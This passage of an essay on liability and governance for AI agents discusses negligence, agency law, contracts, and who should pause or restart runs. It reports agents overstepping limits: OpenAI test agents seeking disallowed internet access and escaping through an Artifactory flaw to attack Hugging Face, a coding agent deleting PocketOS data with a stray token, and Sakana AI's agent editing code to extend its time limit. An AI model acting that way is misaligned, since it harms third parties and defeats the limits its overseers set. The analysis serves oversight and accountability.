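In most countries that means proving negligence, which requires showing that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss that it could have foreseen. Early warnings make it easier to prove that the loss was foreseeable. If Hugging Face sued, it could point out that a team at OpenAI had noticed disallowed internet access in May, and that on-call staff let a run continue in June. OpenAI could answer that the agents later got out through a flaw in Artifactory that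 nobody knew about, but that would hardly explain why it kept running agents that were known to look for a way out.

This can discourage oversight, because a developer that monitors its agents closely and records what it finds creates evidence that a later harm was foreseeable, while one that never looks can more easily claim it could not have foreseen the harm. Courts can correct for this by treating a failure to monitor as negligent in itself, and requiring developers to keep logs makes that failure easier to prove.

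The law of agency offers a stricter rule. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because a legal agent must be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

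Users can still be liable for an agent that is treated as an instrument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but it still based the award on the airline's failure to take reasonable care. The two approaches therefore differ when a company has been careful. Suppose the firm with the expense agent had tested it well, limited its permissions and reviewed its flags, and the agent leaked the bank details anyway. The firm would pay under the employer's rule, but under negligence the supplier may have to bear the loss, although it had no say in whether anyone used an agent.

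Criminal law fits even less well. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, but the main US computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a system without authorisation. The agents are not people, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that any employee intended the break-in, so prosecutors may not find anyone with the necessary intent.

Contracts then divide the cost among the companies involved. They cannot take away the rights of an outsider who never signed them, but they can leave the deployer with most of the cost. Suppose the leak costs the supplier £200,000 and the deployer pays it. If the deployer's contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, and those were £12,000, the deployer recovers at most £12,000, even if the model alone caused the leak.

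When an outside firm builds the test environments for an evaluation, as Irregular did for Anthropic, the contract should specify who checks that the environments are closed, who watches the run and who can end it. Otherwise each party may reasonably assume that the other is responsible for these tasks.

### Developer, deployer or both?

Those who hold the developer responsible can build on Singh's argument about the conditions OpenAI created. Singh adds that a company remains responsible for the limits on its agents even when it could not have anticipated exactly how they would cross them. This is persuasive, but OpenAI both built the models and ran the tests, so the incident cannot show how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer.

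The PocketOS deletion is a better test, because the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the hosting company and the customer were all separate. Anyone who would hold the deployer responsible will point to the token that Crane left within the agent's reach. The deployer chooses the task, grants the access and gets the benefit, and it knows how a mistake would harm its customers. The developer knows none of this. But Crane did not know what the token could do, and a small business can rarely find that out for every service it uses.

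Passi and Singh argue for sharing responsibility according to what each party controls. Builders determine whether anyone can inspect an agent and interrupt it, and deployers determine whether their staff have the time and authority to do so. They argue that builders currently design how agents use their discretion, while deployers bear the consequences when it goes wrong. Setting a limit is not enough, because an agent may try to change it. In 2024, Sakana AI's research agent ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. A deployer can choose such a limit but usually depends on the builder to put it where the agent cannot edit it.

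This seems the right approach, but it works only if each task has one owner, because shared responsibility can easily leave no one responsible. For the expense agent, the company might be responsible for the permissions and the daily review of flags, and the developer for monitoring the model and warning customers when it finds a fault.

A third candidate for blame is the person who happened to be closest to the failure. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh object that such assurances treat the user as the safety mechanism, and warn that users may become "moral crumple zones". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for people who absorb the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. An obvious example is the employee who clicked "allow" on an obscure command after approving fifty harmless ones.

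It is fair to blame reviewers who had real control, meaning they saw a clear warning, could have stopped the agent and had time to think. Somebody has to answer for such decisions, and reviewers who could never be blamed would have less reason to be careful. But blaming someone who had eight seconds and one line of code to go on is unfair, and also useless, since the next person in the same job will probably do the same. The AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support, but this is weak protection while the duty is on hold, and it will never cover most office agents.

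### Who decides inside a company

The staff who let OpenAI's run continue in June "advised" that stopping it was not required. That wording does not show who made the decision, or whether anyone thought of it as one. OpenAI now plans to define who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. Its technical report lists these decisions but does not assign most of them to anyone.

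At OpenAI, on-call staff respond to alerts. Above them, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security from outside management.

Each level suits a different decision. Only on-call staff can act within minutes, so they need the power to stop a run without asking permission. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time, and someone can reverse it the next day. A restart can wait and requires facts that no single team has, so the safety group is well placed to decide on it. The board is too slow to make either decision, but it can find out whether executives overruled the safety group and whether anyone was penalized for stopping a run that turned out to be harmless.

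The word "recommendations" is the weak point, because if the safety group only advises, leaders who also answer for the release schedule decide whether to restart. Singh's proposal would let a safety team refuse a restart. Executives could fairly object that this veto lets people with no responsibility for the business halt it indefinitely. A right of appeal to the board's committee, with written reasons from both sides, would answer most of that objection.

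Employees also need a way to report concerns without relying on their managers. At OpenAI, for example, staff reportedly warned executives about unmonitored tests but saw no new safeguards afterwards. The EU code asks developers to protect whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

### Proposals for compulsory verification

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require independent verification of developers' safety. Singh reports that OpenAI has backed this provision. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees'. Large developers have some reason to want a common rule, because it would bind competitors that now avoid the cost and embarrassment of outside scrutiny.

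Because access alone would not be enough, Singh also wants evaluators to have time to check evidence, a scope that includes the company's own decisions, and protection when their conclusions are unwelcome. METR's inquiry at OpenAI had too little time and too narrow a scope, and METR's worry about future invitations shows why evaluators need protection.

The EU has already legislated for stronger powers over the AI systems that its AI Office supervises directly. The Office can now order a company to provide access and explanations, make it retain documents, and appoint independent experts. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, which is up to €5 million a day for a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover. An investigator with these powers would not have to rely on the company's goodwill for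 future access.

Objections to compulsory verification concern secrecy, cost and readiness. Verifiers may see training methods that are worth a great deal to competitors. Regulators can manage this risk fairly well by reading secret material and publishing only their conclusions, although readers then have to take more on trust. Cost matters most to smaller firms, so a rule that begins with the largest developers mostly avoids that problem.

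Readiness is the most serious of these objections, and Europe's experience supports it. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards and the bodies meant to assess compliance were late, which had made the burden heavier than expected. The Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on serious incidents and published only a draft for consultation on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Auditors certifying agents' monitoring today would have no agreed detection rate to test against. They might end up checking only that a company had a monitoring policy, a check OpenAI could have passed in June.

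That is a reason to begin with narrow checks that outsiders can already run. An auditor could plant synthetic attacks and count how many reach a human reviewer, or trigger an alert at three in the morning and time the response. Neither check requires agreement on what makes an agent safe.

Verifying large developers would still not help a business find out what its own agent had done. Passi and Singh advise deployers to buy an agent only if the supplier agrees to log access, independent assessment and clear retention periods, so that they do not depend on the supplier's goodwill after an incident. A bank can insist on such terms, but a firm the size of PocketOS has to accept what the supplier offers, so it would need a regulator or a trade body to make these terms standard.
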